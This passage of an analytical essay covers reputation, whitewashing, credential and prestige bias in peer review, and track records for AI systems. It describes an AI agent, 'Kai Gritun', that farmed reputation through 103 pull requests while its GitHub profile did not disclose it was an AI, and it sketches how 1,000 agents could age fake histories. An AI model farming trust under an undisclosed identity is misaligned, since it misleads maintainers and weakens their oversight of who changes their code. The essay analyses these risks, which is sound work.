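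A check of Jia Tan's record before February 2024 would have correctly found that he was a good contributor. His record showed that he could write useful code, but it was weak evidence of his intentions, because a community can't learn much about what someone wants from their behaviour while good behaviour serves their plan.

The checking rule, *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*), helps explain the failure. If an author with standing worth 19 can gain only 1 by cheating, checking just over 5% of claims is enough. If the gain is 1,000, as it might be for secret access to a large share of the world's servers, the community has to check about 98%. But projects tend to review a contributor's work less as trust grows. Jia Tan could approve his own release, so checking was lightest when he had the most to gain from a bad one.

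The XZ attack still gives some support to the view that reputation is hard to fake. It took years, a great deal of real work and probably several people, and it failed by luck. Few people who want to push a false argument would go to such trouble.

### Histories built in days

A case in February 2026 suggests that faking a reputation may no longer take years. An AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program called PouchDB, and offered to work on it. The agent's GitHub profile dated from 1 February, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Within days the agent had opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects. Its changes were accepted by 22 of those projects, some of which are important to many other programs. The profile did not disclose that it belonged to an AI agent, and Lawson knew only because the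 agent said so in its email.

Socket, the software security company where Lawson works, calls this reputation farming. The agent also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to look experienced. Socket sells protection against attacks of this kind and benefits from alarm about them, but it acknowledges that the agent's changes were harmless and improved the projects. The agent had 23 accepted changes but was still far from the position Jia Tan reached, because nobody had given it the right to approve its own work.

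The case weakens one way of telling fake accounts from real ones. He and colleagues found that about 78% of the accounts they flagged did almost nothing on GitHub except give stars. The accounts rarely opened pull requests or wrote comments, which the researchers considered considerably harder to fake. An AI agent can do both continuously. A program that looks for empty histories would pass Kai Gritun, whose history was busy and included work approved by human reviewers in 22 projects.

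Other maintainers have seen similar patterns but could not tell what was behind them. In *Simon DeDeo's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, DeDeo describes a contributor who implausibly claimed to work at Microsoft and had submitted pull requests to unrelated projects, including one for managing festivals. DeDeo wondered whether a person was using AI to build credibility for a job application or an AI was acting alone. One reply claimed, based on an impression rather than a count, that agents now write virtually all pull requests.

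For now, a long history is harder to fake than an argument because it takes years to build. A model can write 100 pull requests in an afternoon, but nobody can open an account today that is already ten years old. Attackers can get around this by starting early. A patient person with 1,000 agents could let 1,000 modest histories age and use them when needed, and nobody would find anything wrong with the accounts until then.

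### Starting again under a new name

Attackers who get caught can often drop the account and open another, which is known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who told an online support group in the 1990s that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When members found out that she had made the story up, she moved to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard from claiming to be dying of AIDS.

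Communities respond by distrusting newcomers, which also does harm. After a girl who said she was 15 deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they really had premature babies. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

Friedman and Resnick model the harm done when people can escape a bad reputation by changing names. Members meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fixed share of members leaves and newcomers replace them. When names are permanent, members can punish known cheats, and nearly everyone cooperates. When members can change names freely, a cheat can return looking like a newcomer.

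The group can still make cheating unprofitable if newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. Compared with full cooperation, the group loses a share of its earnings equal to

α ÷ (2 − α),

where α is the share of members that leaves each round. With a tenth leaving, the loss is about 5%, and with a fifth it is about 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better. Real communities have found their own versions. New sellers on eBay accept lower prices, and people who trade cards for the game Magic expect the partner without a reputation to send first.

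Easy access to new names also undermines the checking rule. Suppose an author's standing is worth 19, but she could soon get the same treatment under a new name at a loss of 1. She then loses only 1 by being caught, so the share of claims that the community has to check rises from just over 5% to just over 50%. If 1,000 claims arrive each month, checkers have to examine about 500 of them instead of about 50.

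### What each defence costs honest members

A community can make it harder to start over under a new name by imposing a fee, a waiting period or a spell of poor treatment. Honest newcomers bear this burden too, which raises the question of how heavy it should be. The table assumes that an unsound claim gains its author 1 unit, that one check uses 1 unit, and that a caught author loses only what it takes to get a new name. For each honest member, it adds the burden of entry to the effort the community spends checking that member's claims.

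| Price of a new name | Share of claims to check | Total cost, member who makes 10 claims | Total cost, member who makes 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 50% | 6 | 51 |
| 4 | just over 20% | 6 | 24 |
| 9 | just over 10% | 10 | 19 |
| 19 | just over 5% | 19.5 | 24 |

High barriers to entry suit communities of regulars. When a newcomer has only a single correction to offer, it is easier to check the correction than to make them clear a high barrier. The best barrier also gets lower as AI makes checking easier, since a community that can check contributions easily and reliably has less reason to impose one.

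Friedman and Resnick point out that a slow registration process wastes everybody's time, while a fee only moves money from one person to another. Slow registration is also a weaker deterrent to AI agents, which don't find forms tedious. But a fee affects rich and poor people differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters 100 times less to wealthy members than to poor ones. A fee high enough to deter wealthy members from cheating keeps poor members out, and the best compromise often excludes some of the poor and still fails to deter the richest.

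Deposits are gentler, because honest members get their money back, but someone has to decide who loses theirs. Suppose the deposit is 19 and the community checks 5% of claims. If checkers wrongly condemn 2% of the sound claims they check, an honest author who makes 100 claims has about a 10% chance of losing her deposit. On a disputed subject like Lind's, where checkers might be wrong 20% of the time, her chance is about 63%. Deposits therefore suit claims with clear answers, such as whether a reference exists. They also need a central judge whom members trust, and Friedman and Resnick doubted that people on the internet would accept one.

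"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" prefers a system that issues each person one unreplaceable pseudonym per community, an idea that personhood credentials revive. Honest newcomers then don't have to put up with distrust until they prove themselves, but they depend on whoever issues the pseudonyms. Douceur's proof in "The Sybil Attack" implies that some such authority is unavoidable. Limiting people to one pseudonym would have done little against Jia Tan, the persona behind the XZ Utils backdoor, because that attack needed only one trusted identity.

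The remaining option is to make vouchers share the penalty. arXiv's endorsers risk little, but a stricter community could lower the voucher's standing too. If a voucher would lose 19 and thinks there is a 5% chance that a newcomer is dishonest, she expects to lose almost 1 each time she vouches, and she gains nothing. She will vouch for former students and colleagues and turn strangers down.

The community also has to trace penalties back through the chain of vouches. When one of Max's fake accounts vouches for another, penalizing the first takes away nothing he values, so the penalty has to reach the first real person who let him in. That person may have vouched for him years earlier because he did good work, as any of Jia Tan's colleagues could have done, and members who know they might be penalized for such a mistake will vouch less often.

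## Who is shut out when credentials and prestige decide

People who refuse to vouch for strangers, employers who interview only graduates, and editors who read familiar names first all save time, but they turn away some people whose work is good. They rarely learn what they missed. To measure the loss, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only the name on it.

### One paper under three names

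Vernon Smith won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations by December 2021. Sabiou Inoua, a research associate at Smith's university, had 42. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper that Smith and Inoua wrote together to measure how much an author's name matters.

A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith or Inoua, and the rest named nobody. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named nobody received a copy that showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. They couldn't look up the authors, because the team had not posted or presented the paper anywhere.

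| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Each row has about 100 reviewers. Those who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to the support for the conclusions, and even to the figures and tables.

The gap widens when an editor consults two reviewers. If they judge independently, the chance that neither recommends rejection is 60% with Smith's name on the paper, 27% with no name and 12% with Inoua's. Both reviews partly reflect Smith's fame, so an editor who treats them as separate opinions counts that fame twice.

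This was one paper at one journal, with two authors about as far apart in fame as possible, so an author's name probably has a smaller effect in most cases. Reviewers also choose what to review, and those who accepted after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation judged the paper more mildly. With those reviewers included, his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage still was.

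### Reviewing with and without names

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect across a whole conference on web search and data mining. They randomly assigned reviewers to a single-blind group, which could see authors' names and institutions, or a double-blind group, which could not. Each paper had two reviewers from each group.

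Letting reviewers see the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who can't see the names has a 40% chance of recommending a paper, seeing them raises that chance to about 52% if the paper has a famous author and about 58% if it comes from a top company.

Names also affected which papers reviewers asked to read. Single-blind reviewers volunteered for 22% fewer papers than double-blind reviewers and favoured those from top institutions. Because the two groups didn't review a random mix of papers, the later gap in scores is harder to interpret. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

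Other evidence also suggests that outsiders do worse when reviewers see authors' names, with exceptions. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers saw names. But in an experiment published in 1991, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to be reviewed with or without authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues report that authors from the lowest-ranked institutions did about equally well either way, while authors from middle-ranked institutions, foreign authors and authors outside academia did better when reviewers saw their names.

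### Whether the names carry real information

If authors at leading institutions write better papers on average, a reviewer who favours them may be making a reasonable guess about the parts of a paper she can't check.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied whether institutional prestige affected acceptance at ICLR, the machine-learning conference, from 2019 to 2025. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers and publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. When reviewers' scores don't settle whether a paper is accepted, an organiser called an area chair decides. Among 10,416 such borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than papers with the same scores that had one. The gap was 3.4 points when the authors had posted the paper online before the decision, so that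 the area chair could have found out who they were, and 0.2 points otherwise.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether area chairs had set a higher bar for outsiders. If the chairs had, outsiders' papers should have done better afterwards than insiders' papers with the same scores, among both accepted and rejected papers. The researchers compared later citations, novelty and the journals or conferences that eventually published the rejected papers. None of their 27 tests, which also covered authors' countries and gender, showed a higher bar.

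This is the best evidence that prestige can accurately indicate quality. It is not conclusive, because fame also affects citations and publication, which could make insiders' papers look better than they are. The researchers adjusted citations for how widely the authors' earlier work had been cited, but no adjustment is likely to remove this bias completely.

Even when a university's reputation is an accurate clue to quality, a strong paper from an obscure university gets a lower rating because of weaker papers by other people there, and the author can't change this by improving the paper. The conference may still make slightly better decisions on average, but it hid the authors' names so that reviewers would judge the work.

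### Whether AI reviewers favour famous authors

Most experiments find that prestige sways AI reviewers, even though they have no friends to help and no career to protect. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, gave five recent models 600 ICLR submissions and changed only the description of the author. For four of the five, ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when the description changed from a little-published researcher to a senior one with over 100,000 citations. Claude Opus 5's ratings rose by 0.5 points.

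Such a shift matters most near the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues also studied human ratings of more than 18,000 ICLR 2026 submissions and found that reputation had the largest effect on submissions with average ratings near the borderline and hardly any effect on clear accepts and clear rejects.

Judging by prestige may hurt outsiders more than it helps insiders. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), researchers told AI reviewers that a paper came from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". The first label raised scores by 0.25 points, and the second lowered them by 0.72. Human reviewers in the Nobel experiment instead helped the insider more than they hurt the outsider. The laureate Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 percentage points, and the lesser-known Inoua's raised it by 17.

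How much an author's prestige affects a model's review depends on the model and the outcome measured. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o mini judge ten papers under invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the little-known universities got lower quality scores in every field, but the effects on rejection were smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correction. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, found that nine older models usually gave a paper the same rating whichever university was listed. When the ratings differed, the higher-ranked university usually got the better one. One model listed the University of Lagos affiliation as a minor concern because the authors might lack resources. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*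 (2026), two models gave nearly identical scores whether the author was prestigious, obscure or hidden.

An editor can remove the names from a paper before giving it to an AI reviewer, which is much easier than keeping a human expert from recognising a colleague's work. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) found that four models could rank anonymous economics papers roughly in line with the standing of the journals that had published them. But a model may still recognise a paper without the names. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or news coverage. It stopped recognising the papers only after the researchers rewrote the titles and abstracts.

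### Degrees, target schools and referrals

On Freelancer.com, reputation scores predicted callbacks better after cover letters became easy to write. Employers who recruit graduates have no such scores, and some are relying more on where an applicant studied.

In an August 2026 Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey of 2,500 US employers, 48% expected AI to make college degrees more important over the next five years and 26% expected the opposite (Palmer, 2026, *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important*). Four in five preferred a candidate with a degree even for a job that didn't require one. Lumina promotes education after high school, so it has an interest in this result. Employers' expectations also may not match what they do later.

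Lumina's Courtney Brown gave two explanations for why employers require degrees. One is that employers want judgment and communication skills, which they think degrees develop. The other, which she offered as speculation about large companies, is that requiring a degree shrinks a large pool of applications. The second would hold even if students learned nothing at college, as in Spence's model.

Angelo (2026) reports in *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring* that 26% of companies recruited only from a shortlist of schools in 2025, up from 17% in 2022, according to a survey of more than 150 companies by the research firm Veris Insights. Most firms now recruit from about 30 of the roughly 4,000 US colleges. Recruiters said that AI-written résumés look alike, which leads some of them to rely on university prestige again. They also cited the expense of visiting many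 campuses and a weaker commitment to diversity, so AI explains only part of the change.

Referrals are another substitute. The economist Judd Kessler, writing in Knowledge at Wharton, argues that a recommendation keeps its value even if an AI writes it, because a former employer has agreed to stand behind it. In an experiment, he and Sara Heller gave recommendation letters to randomly selected young people who had worked summer jobs. Access to a letter raised employment by 4.5% over the following year and earnings by 4.9% over four years.

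These workers didn't need well-connected parents, because their supervisors had already seen them work. Vouching can therefore bring outsiders in when someone who has seen their work takes the time to write about it. Kessler also recommends meeting a firm's employees over coffee, since an hour spent that way can't be spent on anything else. Such meetings work much better for applicants who live nearby and know whom to ask.

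### How small advantages grow

The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1968 how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Credit brings grants, better colleagues and invitations, which make the next success more likely.

Suppose a career has five hurdles, such as a first paper, a first post and a first grant. Two researchers are equally able, but one has a well-known supervisor, which gives them a 60% chance at each hurdle instead of the other's 50%. The first clears all five about 7.8% of the time and the second about 3.1%, so a small advantage at each step makes the first about two and a half times as likely to succeed. An observer who later compares their records will see a real difference in achievement and may conclude that the supervisor's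 reputation was a reliable guide to ability.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related wrong in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when listeners believe her less than her evidence deserves. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice when the cause is prejudice about the kind of person she is. Her example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose true account the white jury does not believe. Testimonial injustice wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things, and it deprives listeners of the knowledge she offers.

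Fricker does not count every mistaken doubt as an injustice, since a listener can make an honest error. Reviewers who marked Inoua's paper down may only have inferred too much from an unfamiliar name. But the group's loss is the same whether the doubt is unjust or an honest error. *Need or Reputation? (2026)* adds that when readers treat journal rankings as marks of credibility, scholars whom prestigious journals exclude for reasons other than merit may also lose their standing as sources.

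### Information cascades

Prestige can also waste the knowledge of people inside the group. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who watch one another can all ignore their own knowledge, a pattern they called an information cascade.

In a standard version, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and 100 readers vote on it in turn. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Readers can see the earlier votes but not the earlier hints.

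1. The first reader votes according to her hint.
2. If the second reader's hint agrees with that vote, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the first two both vote "true" and the third reader's hint says "false". The two votes outweigh her hint, leaving a 57% chance that the claim is true, so she votes "true".
4. The fourth reader realises that the third would have voted "true" whatever her hint was. He learns nothing from her vote, faces the same choice and votes "true" as well. So does everyone after him.

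If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third reader is in the same position as the first. The crowd settles on the right answer about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than one reader alone. If all 100 readers had written down their hints before seeing any votes, the majority would almost always have been right.

A famous first voter starts the cascade at once. If the others believe her hint is right 80% of the time, the second voter should copy her even when his own hint points to a different answer. The other 99 hints then have no effect, so the crowd is right exactly as often as she is, even if her reputation is undeserved and she is right only 60% of the time.

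Collecting judgments before anyone shares them, or asking junior members to speak first, prevents cascades. They are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. One reader who publishes a real test can reverse the crowd's judgment if others read the result.

### Experts who protect their standing

Experts may also hide what they know to protect their reputations. In *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found that an expert who wants to look well informed generally can't convey everything she knows, because she is tempted to shade her report towards what people already expect.

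Suppose most people think a new tax has an 80% chance of raising revenue. Half of all experts are good, with private evidence that points the right way 90% of the time. The other half have evidence that points the right way only 50% of the time, and no expert knows which kind she is. If one expert's evidence suggests that the tax will fail, she still puts its chance of success at 63% after weighing that evidence against the general view.

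An expert's audience takes her prediction at face value and waits for the result. They start with a 50% estimate that she is a good expert, which they raise to 64% if she is right and lower to 17% if she is wrong. Her expected standing is 47% if she predicts success and 34% if she predicts failure. She therefore predicts success, as she would have if her evidence had pointed the other way, so the audience learns nothing from her prediction.

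The audience could fix the problem in this example by asking for a probability and rewarding the answer with a proper scoring rule. She would then do best by saying 63%, while an expert with favourable evidence would say 90%, so the audience could tell them apart. The type of reward matters, though. In related work, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasters who compete for a single prize exaggerate how much they differ from everyone else.

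In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued that managers may copy one another's investments because a mistake everybody makes does less harm to any one manager's reputation. Newcomers with little reputation to protect may be more willing to say something unpopular, so a group that excludes them can lose dissent as well as talent.

### Ten places for newcomers

One proposed remedy is for readers to filter by lasting reputation but occasionally sample newcomers, so that they have a chance of being noticed. A commenter suggested this on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

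Artem Rudnev, a civil engineer from Ukraine, replied that AI-generated text would flood the newcomers' channel too, so newcomers would need both a good argument and some proof of work or credibility, which takes resources. He expected organisations to end up keeping reputation lists. The other commenter answered that readers would still mainly judge what people said, and that a system could be flexible enough not to entrench those already in it. Rudnev agreed that readers would still judge content, but only after deciding whether the author was worth their time. He has some experience of the problem, since he says he came to AI safety from outside the field and uses AI for English translation, and his profile shows a forum reputation of 10 points.

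The arithmetic partly supports his worry. If readers reserve ten places and 100 newcomers apply, each has a 10% chance of being read. If 5,000 apply, the chance is 0.2%. The group's loss depends on who the extra 4,900 are. If a fifth of the applicants are worth reading in both cases, filling the ten places at random turns up about two good newcomers either way, although far more good ones go unread when 5,000 apply. But if one person used a language model to send all 4,900 extra entries and they are worthless, readers will find a good newcomer only about once in 25 rounds.

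The table takes this second case, with 20 good newcomers among the 100 real ones, and compares ways of choosing the ten.

| How readers choose the ten | Good newcomers read per round, on average |
|---|---|
| Lottery among all 5,000 entries | 0.04 |
| Lottery with one entry per person | 2.0 |
| AI passes 80% of good entries and 5% of the rest, then a lottery | 0.6 |
| AI passes 80% of good entries and 1% of the rest, then a lottery | 2.4 |

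When a lottery picks the winners, nobody can win by writing to please a judge. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a basic check. But one person could defeat a lottery by submitting thousands of entries. Limiting each person to one entry, for instance with personhood credentials, would mostly solve this.

Small deposits are a weaker deterrent when a lottery decides which entries get read. If each entry requires a $5 deposit, and readers keep the deposits of worthless entries they open, the flooder must put up $24,500. But readers open only about ten entries, so he loses about $49 and gets the rest back. A nonrefundable $5 fee would cost him the full $24,500, but even if it kept him out, honest newcomers would pay an average of $50 for each time somebody read their work.

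With **AI triage**, a model can read every entry. Litvak's best reviewer cost 30 cents per paper, so 5,000 entries would cost $1,500 at that rate. The last two rows of the table show that the value of triage depends mostly on how much rubbish gets through. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models varied widely in spotting AI-generated economics papers, and that fakes written by Claude tended to get the highest ratings. Rudnev objects that filters reward confidence, conventional structure and institutional familiarity, so people learn to write for the filter. People can test the filter by reviewing a random sample of what it rejects, as with the pull requests that Vouch closes.

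Blind review protects newcomers once somebody is reading their work, but it doesn't bring them readers. It also works poorly when it is optional. The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* describes a study of 156,015 submissions to 57 journals from IOP Publishing, a physics publisher that strongly encouraged authors to anonymise their papers. Authors with more citations were less likely to do so. If that becomes common knowledge, reviewers will take a missing name as a sign that the author is obscure.

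### What a credential does for an outsider

Supporters of credentials can argue that the realistic alternative is often worse for outsiders. An employer with 250 applications won't study them all, and if she ignores degrees, she may hire her colleagues' friends. An applicant without contacts may still be able to pass an exam and show the certificate to employers who have never met her. This can be her easiest honest way to signal her ability, because she has to earn the certificate only once.

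The American Economic Association accepted part of this argument when it ended double-blind review in 2011. According to Tomkins and colleagues, its reasons included the difficulty of keeping authors anonymous and the loss of useful information, such as conflicts of interest.

A credential helps outsiders only if they can get one without already being insiders. An open exam with a low fee meets that condition much better than a shortlist of 30 colleges, and a degree that takes four years and a large loan falls somewhere in between. The credential also has to reflect what people can do. Goldman warns that a credential is only as reliable as the field that grants it, and this applies to employers too.

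Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, half of them graduates, and can interview ten. Thirty of the graduates and ten of the others could do the job well. Interviewing ten applicants at random would find two suitable people on average. Interviewing ten random graduates would raise the average to three, but it would exclude the ten suitable non-graduates.

If the employer reserves one interview for a non-graduate chosen at random, she finds 2.8 suitable people instead of 3, but she keeps collecting evidence about non-graduates. Without that interview, she would never discover that AI tutoring, for example, had raised the number of suitable non-graduates from ten to 30. She would hire only graduates, and their success would seem to confirm that she was right to require a degree.

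## Whether AI systems should have track records of their own

Kai Gritun, the agent that got changes into 22 software projects within days, was a newcomer too. A maintainer had to decide whether its history could count for or against anyone. Some writers hold that an AI system can't have a reputation because it can't be held responsible for what it produces, so the person who publishes its output must be. Others reply that measuring reliability only takes counting how often a system is right or wrong, which works for a thermometer and should work for a language model.

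### When nobody stands behind the text

Yudkowsky argued that once a reader has evaluated an argument, its author stops mattering. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects that readers also care about the thinking behind a text. Two people could publish identical paragraphs, one after months of work and the other after a lucky guess, and a reader would be right to treat them differently.

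Benson-Tilsen argues that a person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Readers can remember how often she was right and on which subjects. They can ask what she meant, what she considered and rejected, and how sure she is. They can also trace a claim to its source. If Bob calls Alice a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, David may want to shun her, but if Bob and Carol both relied on Eve, he has only one accuser. Benson-Tilsen describes a sentence from a model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and readers can't question it as they could a person.

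He therefore puts the burden on whoever publishes the text. If it contains something surprising that she hasn't checked, she doesn't know enough to post it. If she has checked it, she could write something better herself. If nothing in it is surprising, she has little reason to post it. But someone who has checked a text can't always write a better one, since many people who know a subject write badly, particularly in a second language.

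Several commenters disputed the premise that there is no thinking behind a model's output. One pointed out that GPT-5 tests and corrects its own work on hard tasks. Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant the kind of investigation that creates new concepts. That claim is harder to defend now that models solve famous open problems in mathematics, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because he argues that even if models had minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who posts it. Another commenter made the same point about ghostwriters, who used to be too expensive to cause much trouble.

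Another comment compares two posts. One gives a number that anyone can confirm is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model wrote both, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. Many texts mix the two kinds of content. Lind's report contains calculations that a statistician can rerun, but it might also state that she tried no other models, which is evidence only if it comes from someone who knows.

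### LessWrong's rules for AI text

LessWrong, the forum where Benson-Tilsen published his essay, has tried to turn this idea into rules. Its earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include only what they had verified and understood, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the style rule banned most AI text, though the moderators enforced it unevenly on established users.

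LessWrong's moderators changed their LLM policy in 2026 and explained the change in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a marked block that names the model. They don't need a block for code, lightly edited text, or their own account of something they researched with a model's help. A detector scores each post, and the site automatically rejects those above a threshold, including posts by established users.

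The moderators took their reasoning partly from Benson-Tilsen but left open whether models have minds. They think it is enough that someone else produced the text. If a reader asks an author why she is so confident in a sentence, she should not have to answer that she didn't write it and isn't confident in it.

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his widely read posts. He dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it in his own style, and edits the result. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it. A moderator answered that even respected users often misjudge whether they meet that standard. But the moderators, whose detector had scored Nanda's posts at zero, agreed that light editing of dictated text needs no block, and they offered to look at doubtful cases before publication.

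The moderators want to know whether an author can defend the claims, but the detector tests only the prose. It therefore rejects an author who has checked everything but kept the model's wording, and accepts one who has checked nothing but rewritten the model's text until it passes. Questions from readers would distinguish these authors better, but they take up readers' time.

One commenter proposed giving AI agents named accounts. Each agent would earn karma, the forum's tally of readers' votes, and state whether it endorsed a text that its underlying model had helped write.

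### Reliability without a mind

Philosophers have mostly reserved the word "testimony" for people. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind this: a testifier must intend to tell someone something, others must be able to judge her as a rational and responsible agent, and a listener must be able to trust her, not merely rely on her as one would a shelf.

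Freiman accepts that AI systems meet none of these conditions, but people still get beliefs from them. He believes his car's navigation system when it announces that a road is closed, and a conversation with ChatGPT changed his views on affirmative action. He therefore proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition or lets the listener infer one.
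2. An AI system generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
3. Receiving it feels much like hearing the same thing from a person.

A recorded station announcement fails the second condition because somebody wrote it beforehand. So does a message from Freiman's brother that his phone reads aloud.

Freiman attributes responsibility for AI-testimony to the people and institutions behind the system. Because so many people contribute to one output, he calls dividing responsibility among them a problem of "many hands", which he leaves to future work.

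His full definition says that a person gains knowledge from AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the statement is true. It doesn't require the system to be reliable, so a chatbot that guessed correctly would count as a source of knowledge. A track record could provide the missing evidence of reliability. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions about drug interactions and got 970 right. A pharmacist with a similar question has good reason to expect a right answer, whether or not the model understands anything. But the record doesn't establish who is accountable to the patient if the answer is wrong.

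### What the record belongs to

A person who learns or changes her mind is still the same person, so her track record stays with her, but somebody has to decide what an AI system's track record applies to.

| The record belongs to | What can change without a new name |
|---|---|
| The developer, such as OpenAI | Which models it sells |
| The model | The version, when the developer updates it |
| The version | The instructions and tools that people give it |
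| The agent, meaning a version with particular instructions, tools and memory | Any of these parts, if the operator replaces them |
| The operator, who runs the agent | Every agent the operator runs |

Changing only an AI system's instructions can turn a good track record into a bad one, or the reverse. Jones and colleagues had a single version of GPT-4.5 advise people on reasoning questions, telling it to argue for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. A record for that version would have combined an assistant that was always right with one that was always wrong. Any such record would also have ended when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the last experiment, which forced the researchers to switch to GPT-5.

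A track record for a model alone would miss what tools and the rest of the system add. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, which are often built around such models.

A narrow record describes the system more accurately but takes longer to build. A reader can start from the developer's record and give more weight to the agent's own results as they accumulate, much as an employer relies less on a graduate's university after working with her for a year.

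### When the model changes

Suppose a model has made 500 scored claims, of which 450 were right. The developer updates it, and the new version is right only 70% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. The table shows the accuracy a reader would estimate under three rules for treating the old claims.

| Weight of old claims | On release day | After 50 new claims, 35 right | After 500 new claims, 350 right |
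|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Half | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| None | No estimate | 70% | 70% |

If the old claims keep full weight, the estimate takes 500 new claims to fall even to 80%, or 250 if they count for half. Ignoring the old claims reveals the decline much sooner, but after only 50 new claims the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. If the update had changed nothing, a reader who ignored the old claims would have thrown away 500 useful results.

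Each rule also gives developers and operators a way to cheat. If old claims count in full, someone can earn trust with a careful version and then replace it with a cheaper one. If they don't count, anyone with a bad record can wipe it by releasing an update, which is whitewashing without a change of name. A community could discount good records after an update and keep bad ones in full, but this would penalize a developer who had really fixed a model. If the old version got 300 of 500 claims right and the new one gets 45 of 50, the combined record shows 63%, although the new version is right 90% of the time.

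A faster test, which people can't take, is to give the old and new versions the same new questions and compare their answers. If they agree on 95 of 100 questions, their accuracy on those questions can't differ by more than five percentage points, and the grader knows this before scoring any answers. The test works only if developers keep old versions running for a while or let an outside body run them.

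### A thousand copies

An operator can run a thousand copies of a model at once. The copies learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, like the followers in Goldman's example who repeat their guru. A reader who treats the copies as independent experts will therefore give their agreement too much weight.

Copies don't always give identical answers, because models choose words partly at random, so they may be worth slightly more than one witness. If *n* sources are equally reliable and *r* is the correlation between their errors, an average of their estimates is about as informative as an average of this many independent ones:

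*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

A thousand copies are equivalent to about two independent sources if the correlation between them is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent sources can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation.

If a thousand copies of a model correctly predict that a bill will pass, scorekeepers should add only one correct prediction to the model's record. Otherwise an operator could quickly build a long record from a single easy question.

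Asking several copies of a model is still useful for finding out how settled its answer is. If 60 copies answer yes and 40 answer no, a user who asks only one would not see the disagreement. If all 100 answer yes, the model is consistent but may still be wrong.

### How AI forecasters score

The best public records of AI systems come from forecasting tournaments, where the organisers choose the questions and events determine the correct answers. AI systems can build records much faster than people. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about events between January and May 2026. A commentator who makes 20 checkable claims a year would need almost 15 years to build a record that long.

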